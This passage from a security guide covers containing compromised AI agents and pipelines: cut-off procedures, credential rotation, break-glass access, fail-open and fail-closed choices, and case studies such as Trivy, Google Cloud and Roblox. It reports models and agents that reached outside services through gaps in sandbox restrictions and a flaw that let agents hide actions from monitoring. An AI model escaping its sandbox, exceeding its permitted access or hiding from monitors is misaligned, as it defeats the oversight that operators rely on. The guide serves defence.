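The damage also continued after the runs ended. Microsoft (2026) observed the campaign reaching KICS, another security scanner, on March 23 and LiteLLM on March 24. Aqua reports that the attackers used stolen publishing tokens to spread a worm through JavaScript packages. Each company that had run the altered Trivy therefore had to replace its own credentials, and could repeat the mistake of Trivy's maintainers.

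### A procedure for the cut-off

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025) gives general advice and leaves detailed procedures to other documents. It has no separate procedure for AI agents, so a company has to work out its own order from how its systems depend on each other. Suppose the online shop discovers that an agent in its pipeline has been reading secrets unrelated to its task. Its responders could proceed as follows:

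1. **Stop new agent and pipeline jobs.** Every new job receives fresh credentials, which an intruder in the pipeline can steal. Responders pause the agent dispatcher and the pipeline's job queue, including scheduled jobs. Turning off the known runners isn't enough, because an intruder may have added others. The Shai-Hulud 2.0 malware registered infected machines as pipeline runners, which could have let its operators send them commands later.
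2. **Close outbound routes.** This stops stolen data from leaving and new commands from arriving, while running machines stay available for examination. Responders have to block the package proxy, web caches and tool gateways as well as the sandboxes' direct connections, since any of these services may provide a transitive path.
3. **Disable the affected identities and the trust that issues their tokens.** Suspending the agent's account stops the agent from logging in. But if the cloud provider still trusts the shop's pipeline, another job can obtain the same role. Responders therefore also remove the trust rule that lets the pipeline exchange its identity for cloud credentials.
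4. **Detach the broker from unaffected clusters.** An intruder who controls the broker could ignore an instruction to disconnect. Responders should therefore delete the connector's permissions inside each cluster, using an account that doesn't depend on the broker.
5. **Preserve logs and disk images.** Responders copy them to a system that the affected accounts can't reach, before anybody deletes a machine. They also copy the memory of running machines where possible, since some credentials and programs exist only there.
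6. **Replace signing keys, then the credentials that depend on them.** An intruder with the old signing key can forge new tokens as fast as responders cancel the existing ones.
7. **Rebuild from verified sources.** Cleaning a machine removes only what responders find. A new machine built from checked files doesn't inherit the changes they missed.
8. **Reconnect one system at a time.** If suspicious activity returns, responders then know which connection to examine first. They should watch each system long enough for its scheduled jobs to run.

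Different people can do the first four steps at the same time, and prepared scripts can shorten them to minutes. The other steps may take days.

Clean-up can easily destroy evidence. The record of Trivy's malicious release job disappeared when the maintainers removed the bad version, so Proulx had to date the attack from a documentation job that the same change had triggered. Disposable runners increase the risk of losing evidence, so a company that uses them needs to send logs elsewhere while each job runs and have a way to keep a suspicious runner instead of deleting it.

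Before a rebuild, responders also have to check the workflow files, the outside actions those files load and the machine that runs the build, as well as the source code. The malicious code was never in Trivy's main branch, because the release job fetched it from outside during the build.

### What does each action leave working?

Stopping a job doesn't revoke the tokens it obtained. If the agent copied a cloud credential with 24 hours left, the intruder can use it from another computer until it expires, even after the job, the runner and the agent are gone. Disabling the agent's identity may not help, because many services check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether the account still exists.

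| Action | What may still work | How responders can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a job | Tokens the job obtained | Revoke them at the services that accept them |
| Disable an identity | Tokens issued before the change | Reject tokens issued before a set time, or wait for them to expire |
| Change a password | Sessions opened with the old password | End all sessions for that account |
| Create a new signing key | Tokens forged with the old key | Remove the old key from every service that trusts it |
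| Disconnect the broker | Cluster credentials copied from it | Delete those credentials in each cluster |

Of these, the signing key is the most disruptive to replace. Normally a company introduces a new key while services still accept the old one, and retires the old key after all genuine tokens signed with it have expired. During an incident, this overlap also lets the intruder keep forging tokens. If responders revoke the old key immediately, every genuine token signed with it fails too, and people and programs have to log in again.

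Removing malicious software can also break legitimate pipelines. When Trivy's maintainers deleted compromised versions of an installation tool, pipelines that requested those versions failed. GitHub also prevented the maintainers from reusing most of the old version labels for the main action, so they had to publish the original code under new labels.

### Which credentials should responders replace first?

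Responders have to revoke a credential before they issue anything that its holder can read or create. Suppose an organization has 40 credentials to replace, and the intruder has one that gives access to all the others. If responders replace them one by one in random order, the intruder will be able to read, on average, 19.5 of the other 39 replacements. If they revoke the intruder's credential first, the intruder can read none of the replacements.

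Responders often don't know which credential the intruder has. In that case, they can revoke all 40 credentials before issuing any replacements. The Trivy advisory describes its own credential replacement as not atomic, meaning that the changes did not all take effect together. The disadvantage of revoking everything first is that all systems using those credentials stop until the replacements arrive.

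Fear of such outages helps explain why companies leave stolen credentials in place. GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets it detected in public repositories in 2022 still worked four years later, and says teams avoid replacing secrets because doing so might interrupt production. A company can replace credentials faster if it already has a list of which programs use each one, because responders otherwise have to find those programs by seeing what fails.

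Responders need to repair or replace a compromised pipeline or secrets store before using it to distribute new secrets. If the shop sends a new database password through a compromised pipeline or saves it in a compromised store, the intruder gets it at the same time as the checkout program.

No shutdown order works when an intruder can use either of two systems to regain the other. For example, a secrets store may hold the pipeline's deployment key, while the pipeline installs the software that runs the secrets store. Repairing one while the other is compromised achieves nothing, so responders have to stop both, then repair one using a credential and a build machine that depend on neither.

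Replacing a stolen token at least stops whoever has only that token, so Robert goes too far in arguing that a botched replacement of secrets is worse than none. But according to Robert, the botched replacement in the Trivy incident made people believe for 18 days that the incident was over, so a company shouldn't treat replacement as proof of containment. It should also try the old credentials to confirm that services refuse them, and check the logs for any use of the new ones from unexpected places.

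### Break-glass access and other outside routes

Break-glass access is emergency access that works when the normal access system is down or cut off. Responders who have disabled the login service and detached the broker can still use it to enter a cluster or reconfigure the secrets store. It must not rely on the systems it is used to repair. If an emergency password is saved only in the secrets store, responders can't retrieve it when the store is shut down, and an intruder who took over the store may have copied it.

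The shop could create two emergency accounts directly at its cloud provider and in each cluster, and keep their hardware security keys in separate safes. Each use should set off an alarm that the normal administrators can't turn off. Staff should replace the credentials afterwards, because some of the machines they used may have been compromised.

Secrets stores also need offline recovery keys. A store normally encrypts its contents on disk and needs a key to decrypt them after a restart. Many companies get this key automatically from a cloud key service, but the request fails if responders have disabled the identity that makes it. An offline key avoids this problem, but a single copy could be lost or stolen, so the company can divide the key among five people, any three of whom can together open the store. If each person is independently reachable 80% of the time, at least three will be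 reachable about 94% of the time. Requiring all five would reduce this to about 33%.

The shop also needs a way to deploy software without the normal pipeline, since it may have to install a repaired secrets store or fix a flaw in the checkout program while the pipeline is off. It could keep a separate build machine switched off until an incident. Two engineers would select an exact version of the code, check all outside components against recorded digests, build the program and sign it with a key from a safe. They would then install it with the emergency accounts.

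An independent build kept the malware out of Homebrew's copy of Trivy during the Trivy attack. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, compiles Trivy from source on its own machines. The source code was clean, and only the Trivy project's own release job had added the malware. Proulx at first reported that Homebrew had distributed the malicious release but later corrected this. An independent build doesn't help if someone has merged malicious code into the source, or if both builds load the same malicious component.

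Responders also need their own way to communicate. On March 19, the attackers used aqua-bot to delete the public discussion where people were coordinating the response to the February theft. After the team opened a new one, 47 accounts filled it with generic praise within 12 seconds, burying the technical messages. A company that uses the same login service for its agents, chat and video calls could lose its chat and calls when it disables that service. Phone numbers on paper and a chat system with separate accounts are enough to prevent this.

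All these outside routes create their own risks. Emergency accounts have broad permissions and bypass the usual checks, so an intruder may cause an outage to make staff use them on a compromised laptop. Requiring two people and clean, dedicated computers makes this harder. Staff also need regular exercises. Otherwise they may discover during an incident that an emergency account has expired or that the spare build machine needs a password from the secrets store.

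### Who may order the cut-off?

Before an incident, the company has to decide who can authorize each action, because a responder who needs permission from three departments may lose hours. That authority can depend on how disruptive the action is and how easy it is to reverse. At the shop, the engineer on call could pause agents, hold a software release or suspend one agent's identity without asking anyone. A false alarm would then delay work only briefly.

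Shutting down the whole secrets store or the production orchestrator could stop the shop from selling anything. The head of the incident response should decide this with the person responsible for sales, but should be able to decide alone if that person doesn't answer within, say, ten minutes. The team that runs the agents can advise but shouldn't have a veto, since it has a reason to keep its work going. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert.

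Reconnecting a system should require more agreement than disconnecting it, because a mistaken reconnection can restore the intruder's access, which is worse than losing working time to an unnecessary disconnection. At least one person outside the affected team should confirm that the responders have revoked the old credentials and rebuilt the system.

After the Trivy attack, staff at the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, decided to make a broad cut-off. Only a small number of its projects used Trivy's action, but the infrastructure and security teams disabled all the outside actions they had allowed on the basis of GitHub's verification of the creators, according to ASF Infrastructure's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026). The teams acted within about a day of the attack, based on a public analysis by the security company StepSecurity, and warned that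 builds might fail.

Users of a compromised tool can't expect its supplier to warn them individually. Aqua says Trivy has no complete record of its users and no central way to notify them. Companies therefore need to follow public security reports, and someone needs the authority to disable an outside tool at any hour.

### Should isolation be automatic?

Human decisions are often too slow for attacks that take minutes. In the Trivy attack, 39 minutes passed between the change that started the malicious release job and the publication of its files. BoostSecurity's monitoring flagged aqua-bot's unusual activity as it happened. An automatic hold on releases could have kept the malicious program from the public, but it wouldn't have stopped the redirected version labels, which took effect without a release job.

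Whether isolation should be automatic depends on how likely an alarm is to be genuine and how harmful each possible mistake would be. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, D the net loss that immediate isolation prevents if it is, and C the loss that isolation causes if it is not. Automatic isolation is worthwhile on average if pD > (1 − p)C, that is, if p > C/(C + D).

The same alarm can justify automatically pausing one agent but only a phone call about shutting down the whole pipeline, because a mistaken shutdown can cost far more relative to what a correct one saves. Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing one agent costs $50 after a false alarm and saves $50,000 during a real attack. The pause is worthwhile if more than about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. If shutting down all deployment costs $100,000 after a false alarm and saves $1 million during a real attack,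 more than one alarm in 11 must be genuine to justify it.

False alarms can outnumber real attacks. If the shop's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces ten false alarms daily. Pausing ten sessions is a minor inconvenience, but shutting down the pipeline ten times a day would cause more damage than many intrusions, and staff would soon turn off the automatic response.

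Besides using decoy secrets, an intruder with a low-value credential might deliberately set off alarms by sending forbidden requests under another program's name or by putting text in an issue that makes an agent behave suspiciously. If these alarms shut down production, the intruder can cause an outage without permission to change anything there. The intruder may also want to distract responders from activity elsewhere, or make them distrust a detector that would later catch the real theft.

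The company can reduce this danger by linking each automatic action to the identity and machine that caused the alarm. If someone used a decoy secret from an agent's sandbox, the system would isolate that sandbox and suspend its credentials while other agents kept running. This requires a separate identity for each agent and reliable evidence of who sent the request. If a service records whatever name the caller provides, an intruder can give another program's name and cause the system to isolate that program instead.

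After a fixed time, an automatic pause should either expire or go to a person for review, depending on the risk. An agent that labels issues could resume after 30 minutes if nobody finds a problem, but an agent that deploys software should remain paused until someone approves its return. The company can also limit how many systems the automation may isolate in an hour. Once the limit is reached, further alarms must go to a person immediately, because an intruder could otherwise use up the limit with harmless alarms before the real attack.

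The isolation service needs broad authority over other systems, so it is a control plane too. It should be able to suspend identities and close connections, but not create accounts, restore access or read secrets. An intruder who took it over could then cause an outage but couldn't use it to get into the payroll database. Responders would use their emergency access to restore the suspended accounts, so the isolation service must not be able to disable that access.

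## What does isolation cost, and how does it fail?

If a job needs a service to approve or supply something before it can run, the job can't run while that service is down. Suppose a deployment at the online shop needs the pipeline, the secrets store and the access broker, and each works 99.9% of the time. Each is then down for about 9 hours a year. If they fail independently, all three are working 99.7% of the time (0.999³), so the shop can't deploy for about 26 hours a year.

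If the shop runs two copies of each service and needs only one, the expected downtime falls to about 95 seconds a year, assuming the copies fail independently. Copies with the same software and settings often fail together, so the actual downtime may be longer.

Dividing a service affects availability differently from adding another check. If the 200 services in the earlier example share one secrets store, its 9 hours of downtime a year affect all of them. With one store per cluster, each cluster still loses about 9 hours a year, but a typical outage affects only 50 services. Slack moved to an architecture of separable cells after a faulty network link caused errors for its users in June 2021. Dividing control planes may therefore make outages smaller as well as intrusions, as long as the parts don't share a dependency.

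### Review time, extra servers and slower builds

The largest burden is often on people's time. If agents propose 400 changes a day and a person spends three minutes on each, the reviews take 20 hours a day. That would occupy two and a half people working eight-hour days, or five people if each can review carefully for only four hours a day.

Fixed rules can accept some low-risk changes, such as corrections to documentation. If they accept 90% of 400 changes, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 40 in under seven hours. However, an attacker will then try to make a harmful change look like one that the rules accept.

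Goel rates six protective measures qualitatively, with human approval the slowest and the most restrictive for the agent. Goel rates the delay from sandboxes and policy checks as low to medium, but somebody has to write the policies, and an error in one can break a working function or leave a gap in protection.

The table gives rough estimates of these costs for a company the size of the online shop. All the inputs except the monitoring percentage are assumptions that a company should replace with its own figures.

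| Cost | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing changes | 400 changes a day, three minutes each | 20 hours a day |
| Duplicated infrastructure | Three services on three servers each, split into three trust levels | 27 servers instead of 9 |
| Slower builds | 1,000 jobs a day, each 90 seconds longer on a fresh machine without a shared cache | 25 machine-hours a day |
| Maintaining allowlists | 60 repositories, two requests a month each, 15 minutes per request | 30 hours a month |
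| Monitoring agents | $50,000 a month spent on running models, 20% extra for monitoring | $10,000 a month |

Machine time is usually cheap, but the added delays may be significant. If each test run takes 90 seconds longer, an agent that runs the tests 20 times during one task finishes half an hour later. The extra servers also need patching, and a team that had three installations to maintain now has nine. Some of these installations can be small. For example, agents can usually wait for a package proxy to restart, so their proxy may not need a spare.

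In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives a rough estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers, and says this overhead varies substantially between workloads. OpenAI monitors research models with strong hacking skills, so a company whose agents only label issues could probably manage with less.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

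When a layer that checks every request fails, it can stop everything behind it. Google Cloud's Service Control checks whether callers are authorised and within their quotas. Google's incident report, which Ventrata reproduced for its customers in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains how Service Control failed worldwide on June 12, 2025.

Google had added a new quota check two weeks earlier. It installed the code one region at a time so that a fault would show up before it spread. But the new code ran only when a policy triggered it, and none did during the rollout, so the faulty part was never tested.

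At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control couldn't handle the blank fields, so it crashed and restarted repeatedly in each region.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. Full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one of the largest regions, because many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from.

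Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* notes that the main failure did not directly affect infrastructure customers were already running, but that identity and access management was among the services returning errors. A company affected this way can keep serving its own customers with the machines it has, but may be unable to add machines or change anyone's permissions.

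Google had staged the release of its code but not of its policy data. A company that sends a new policy to all its tool gateways at once takes the same risk. It could send the policy to one gateway first, wait an hour, and then update the others. Responders can't wait that long to block a stolen identity, so revocations need a separate, simpler channel that reaches every gateway immediately and can only remove access.

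### Roblox, October 2021

The gaming platform Roblox had a much longer outage of 73 hours. A service with 99.9% availability is down for less than 9 hours a year, so it would take more than eight years to accumulate that much downtime.

Roblox (2022) ran over 18,000 servers with three HashiCorp products. Nomad was the orchestrator, Vault was the secrets store, and Consul was the directory that programs used to find each other. Nomad and Vault both depended on Consul, and one Consul cluster served all of Roblox's backend services. When Consul slowed down, Roblox could not start new containers or retrieve production secrets.

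The cluster had ten machines and could survive losing some, but this didn't help because all ten ran the same software under the same load. A new feature, meant to reduce network traffic, made Consul's programs wait for each other when the load was very high. A separate flaw in a database library slowed some of the machines further.

Engineers first suspected the hardware and moved most of the cluster to more powerful servers, which may have made the problem worse. They then restored an earlier copy of Consul's data and later turned off all non-essential uses of Consul. They switched off the faulty feature about 50 hours after the first symptoms. The repair was harder because the monitoring systems also depended on Consul, so engineers lacked measurements of the system they were repairing.

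Restarting took most of another day. The tool that deployed Roblox's caches could adjust a running system but had trouble building a large one from scratch. Once the caches worked, engineers readmitted players roughly 10% at a time to avoid overloading them.

Roblox later removed its monitoring's dependence on Consul, gave some critical services their own Consul clusters and began work on a second data centre. Although the outage did not involve an intruder, responders who shut down a secrets store during an attack would have to restart their systems in much the same way, so their recovery plan needs to work from a complete shutdown.

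### Should a check fail open or closed?

A check fails open if it lets requests through when it can't reach a decision, and fails closed if it refuses them. After the June outage, Google promised to divide Service Control into separate modules that fail open. This works well for quotas, since the worst result is that some customers briefly use more than their share, but a login check that failed open would let anyone in.

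Intruders can also cause failures. If a tool gateway fails open when it has too much work, an agent can flood it with harmless requests and then send a forbidden one. If the gateway fails closed, the same flood causes an outage but gives no new access. The right choice depends on what each request could do, so one system may need both:

| System | What can continue without the check | What should stop |
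|---|---|---|
| CI/CD pipeline | Building and testing code in jobs without secrets | Signing, deployment and every other job with secrets |
| Secrets store | Running programs using credentials they already have, until these expire | New logins, new credentials and policy changes |
| Tool gateway | An agent's work on files inside its sandbox | Every tool call that leaves the sandbox |

A third possibility is to keep using the last policy that worked, which network engineers call failing static. A gateway that receives an unreadable policy can reject it and continue with the previous one. An intruder who blocks updates could then preserve permissions that the company wants to withdraw, so the old policy should expire after a set time.

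The lifetime of credentials determines how long programs can work without the secrets store. If programs renew each credential halfway through its life and the store is down for 40 minutes, all programs with 15-minute credentials lose access 7.5 to 15 minutes into the outage. One-hour credentials have 30 to 60 minutes left when the outage begins, so a third of the programs using them lose access. Programs with four-hour credentials all keep access because they have at least two hours left.

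Short lifetimes therefore limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but they require a more reliable store. The shop could give agents 15-minute credentials, because their work can wait, and give the reviewed checkout program four-hour ones. Failing closed also makes break-glass access more important, because somebody has to repair the check while it refuses all normal requests.

### What containment cost AI developers in 2026

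OpenAI's response to the July intrusion gives some idea of how disruptive it is to add isolation late. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company shut down the container service it used for training on July 20. It also paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume.

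OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In this form of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were also on hold until staff could move them to better-protected environments. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

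OpenAI describes the result of the pause as "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. Only part of this can be attributed to isolation. The July intrusion was one reason for the pause, but OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it used the time to extend its monitoring as well as its isolation.

On September 20, an agent in a training run reached an outside service through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the training pause lasted no more than 11 days.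 OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model from the stopped run, so it lost at least part of what it had spent on that run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that took staff away from other work, beginning in early April, months before the company disclosed its own incidents. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent an average of two months on this work, the total would be 25 engineer-years, but Anthropic doesn't publish the actual durations.

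The work included blocking all outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, making internal services verify each other's identity, and retiring some shared services. It mostly did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. On July 30, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from an outside evaluator's environment, where a configuration error had left internet access open.

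Anthropic then paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed manual review or an updated detector. Both companies had a commercial reason to keep training, so their pauses suggest that they considered the weaknesses serious. However, the descriptions of the cost come from the companies themselves, and neither has published a figure that outsiders could check.

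### Forgotten routes and permanent exceptions

A gap in an isolation boundary usually goes unnoticed because ordinary jobs don't use it and the network diagram still shows a closed sandbox. Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the evaluation environment. According to the model's instructions, there was no internet access, but nobody had confirmed this from inside the environment.

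A reachability check runs a small test program before a job begins, in the same sandbox and with the same identity as the agent. The program tries to contact several forbidden destinations, first directly and then through each service the agent may use. It also contacts one permitted destination to confirm that its network connection works, since without one every route would appear closed.

The company also needs to record which requests get out, using an outside test server that it owns. A request that reaches this server has escaped, even if no reply comes back. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, reports that OpenAI looked for cases similar to the one on September 20 and found that other agents had also reached outside services. The monitoring had rated some of these cases less severely than expected. In some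 cases, OpenAI had assumed that an attempt failed because the agent didn't get the information it wanted, although requests had left the isolated environment.

The check should run before every risky job. If it runs once a week, a new gap goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify their configuration before every evaluation. Evaluators should also have the tested model look for a way out of the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

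Exceptions create many of these gaps. An engineer opens a route for one urgent job, the job ends, and the route stays because closing it might break something. A company that grants five exceptions a month and never removes any has 180 after three years. If each one expires after 90 days unless its owner renews it, about 15 are open at any time.

A reachability check can also find exceptions that nobody recorded. The shop can compare the open routes with its written list and close any without an owner. It should close them one at a time during working hours, since some will turn out to be necessary.

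### Shared administrators and untested shutdowns

Two otherwise separate clusters may still share administrators. The simplest test is to try each account from one cluster on the other with a harmless request, then check that there is a reason for every login that succeeds.

Some dependencies become visible only when a system is off. In a rehearsed cut-off, the organization disconnects one control plane at an agreed time, follows its incident plan and records what stops working. Switching off Consul in a test copy of Roblox's systems could have revealed that the monitoring depended on it. Rehearsals should also include recovery, because a secrets store may shut down cleanly but fail to restart if the services it needs are waiting for its secrets.

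Responders should time every step of their response. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring detected the outside access after about 15 minutes, according to Mediafax, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Business Standard reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it ought to stop. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. Faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes. A rehearsal that continued until a job was stopped would have tested the shutdown, which was the step that failed.

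OpenAI had already been developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. It was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when the people on call don't answer an alert. These tools need rehearsals too, preferably with a job designed to ignore a graceful shutdown request.

### Approvals that become a habit

Review protects a company only if reviewers sometimes refuse, and NVIDIA warns that developers who constantly have to approve an agent's actions may start approving them without looking. NVIDIA also considers it inadequate to approve an action once and then let the agent repeat it, because later actions may differ in ways that matter. It recommends narrow allowlists for routine actions, so that people see fewer requests, and only for unusual actions.

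People who review alarms can develop the same habit. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

A company can measure how often reviewers approve harmful changes by adding test cases to the normal review queue. Suppose it inserts 20 harmful changes over a month, with a technical block that keeps them out of production. If reviewers approve six, they miss about 30%. Even if they reject all 20, their true miss rate could be as high as 14%, so the company should keep testing for several months. The test changes also have to resemble ordinary work, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

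Decoy secrets can test the response to alarms in the same way. A member of the security team uses one from an agent's sandbox without warning the staff on call, and measures how long it takes someone to stop the job. If the alarm goes to a mailbox nobody reads, the decoy is useless. Staff will learn to ignore real alarms if the team stages too many, so one test a month is probably enough for a small team.

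### Staff who go around the controls

Isolation also fails when it makes ordinary work so slow or difficult that people bypass it. A developer who has to wait two days for a library may download it on a personal laptop and copy it into the isolated environment. A team whose tool doesn't work with the credential proxy may give the agent the real key. The official system's logs then look better because the risky activity no longer passes through that system.

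Some staff bypass controls by accident. Anthropic is building restrictions into its internal model service so that employees can't unintentionally run agents with weaker safeguards than the company requires. This is more dependable than a written rule because only the safe configuration is available.

Red-teaming, in which people or agents attack a system with its owner's permission, is a good test for such shortcuts. A red team can look beyond the network diagram, searching repositories, chat messages and laptops for keys and checking whether production accepts logins from unlisted machines. OpenAI plans to move from occasional exercises towards continuous red-teaming by its own models. That suits systems that change every day, but the red team's agents need strict containment because their task is to find a way out.

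The company should also measure how long staff wait for permission. If a request for a new library takes ten minutes instead of two days, people have much less reason to avoid the process.

### How well do these tests work?

These sources give the most direct evidence for red-teaming. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. OpenAI had tested the product internally, but CAISI found two new security flaws in the released version.

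CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It later combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could then have controlled the systems the agent could access during the session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. Someone assessing each flaw separately could easily have dismissed both.

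Before OpenAI resumed training in October 2026, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that many web programs use. OpenAI says it fixed them. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

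Anthropic searched records of its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case where a model broke through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various configuration errors that models had used, although none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. These findings support checking configurations often.

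Testing a model's behaviour is a weaker safeguard than isolation. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents, so good behaviour in testing doesn't justify relaxing a model's sandbox.

These results show that tests find flaws, but not how many remain. Two teams testing independently can give a rough estimate. If the first team finds ten flaws and the second finds eight, with four on both lists, the second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If its eight flaws are also 40% of the total, there are about 20. The teams found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first.

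The evidence for reachability checks and rehearsals is less direct. They would have targeted faults that occurred at Anthropic, OpenAI and Roblox, but that judgement is made in hindsight. None of these companies compared similar systems with and without these tests, so their reports can't show how many intrusions the tests prevent.

### Where should a small organisation start?

A company with ten engineers can't run three package proxies or staff a security desk at night, but it can still remove the routes that give an intruder the most for the least effort. In Goel's small experiment, simple measures such as limiting the agent's tools and removing secrets from its environment substantially reduced unsafe behaviour.

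A sensible order would be:

1. **Take production credentials away from agents.** Keep them in a separate pipeline environment that requires a person's approval. Hosted pipeline services often include this, so it may take an afternoon.
2. **Limit outbound connections.** The company should start with the repository host, the model provider and a package source, and add other destinations only when a task needs them.
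3. **Stop agents from changing their own limits.** NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block an agent from writing outside its working folder and from changing configuration files anywhere. Workflow files belong on the same list, and only a person should edit them.
4. **Replace permanent keys and shared accounts.** Workload identity can replace cloud keys in the pipeline, and test and production systems should have different administrators' logins even if the same person uses both.
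5. **Write and rehearse a shutdown.** One page should explain how to pause the agents, revoke their access and get in by the emergency route. Two people should try it every three months.
6. **Add a reachability check and a few decoys.** Both are easy to automate, but they help only if someone receives the alarm and can stop the job.

Prevention comes before detection in this order because a small team is often asleep or busy when an alarm arrives. The company could also run its agents only while somebody is at work. If staff work 40 hours a week, the agents would be off for the other 128, when they might misuse their access unobserved. Results would take longer because the agents would not run overnight.

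Separate clusters, hardware for signing keys and a private access broker can usually wait until the company has several teams, particularly sensitive data or agents that deploy without review. Before then, hosted services are generally safer than control planes that nobody has time to patch. The company should keep its emergency instructions, phone numbers and a recent backup outside its main provider, since an outage like Google's could otherwise make all of them unavailable at once.
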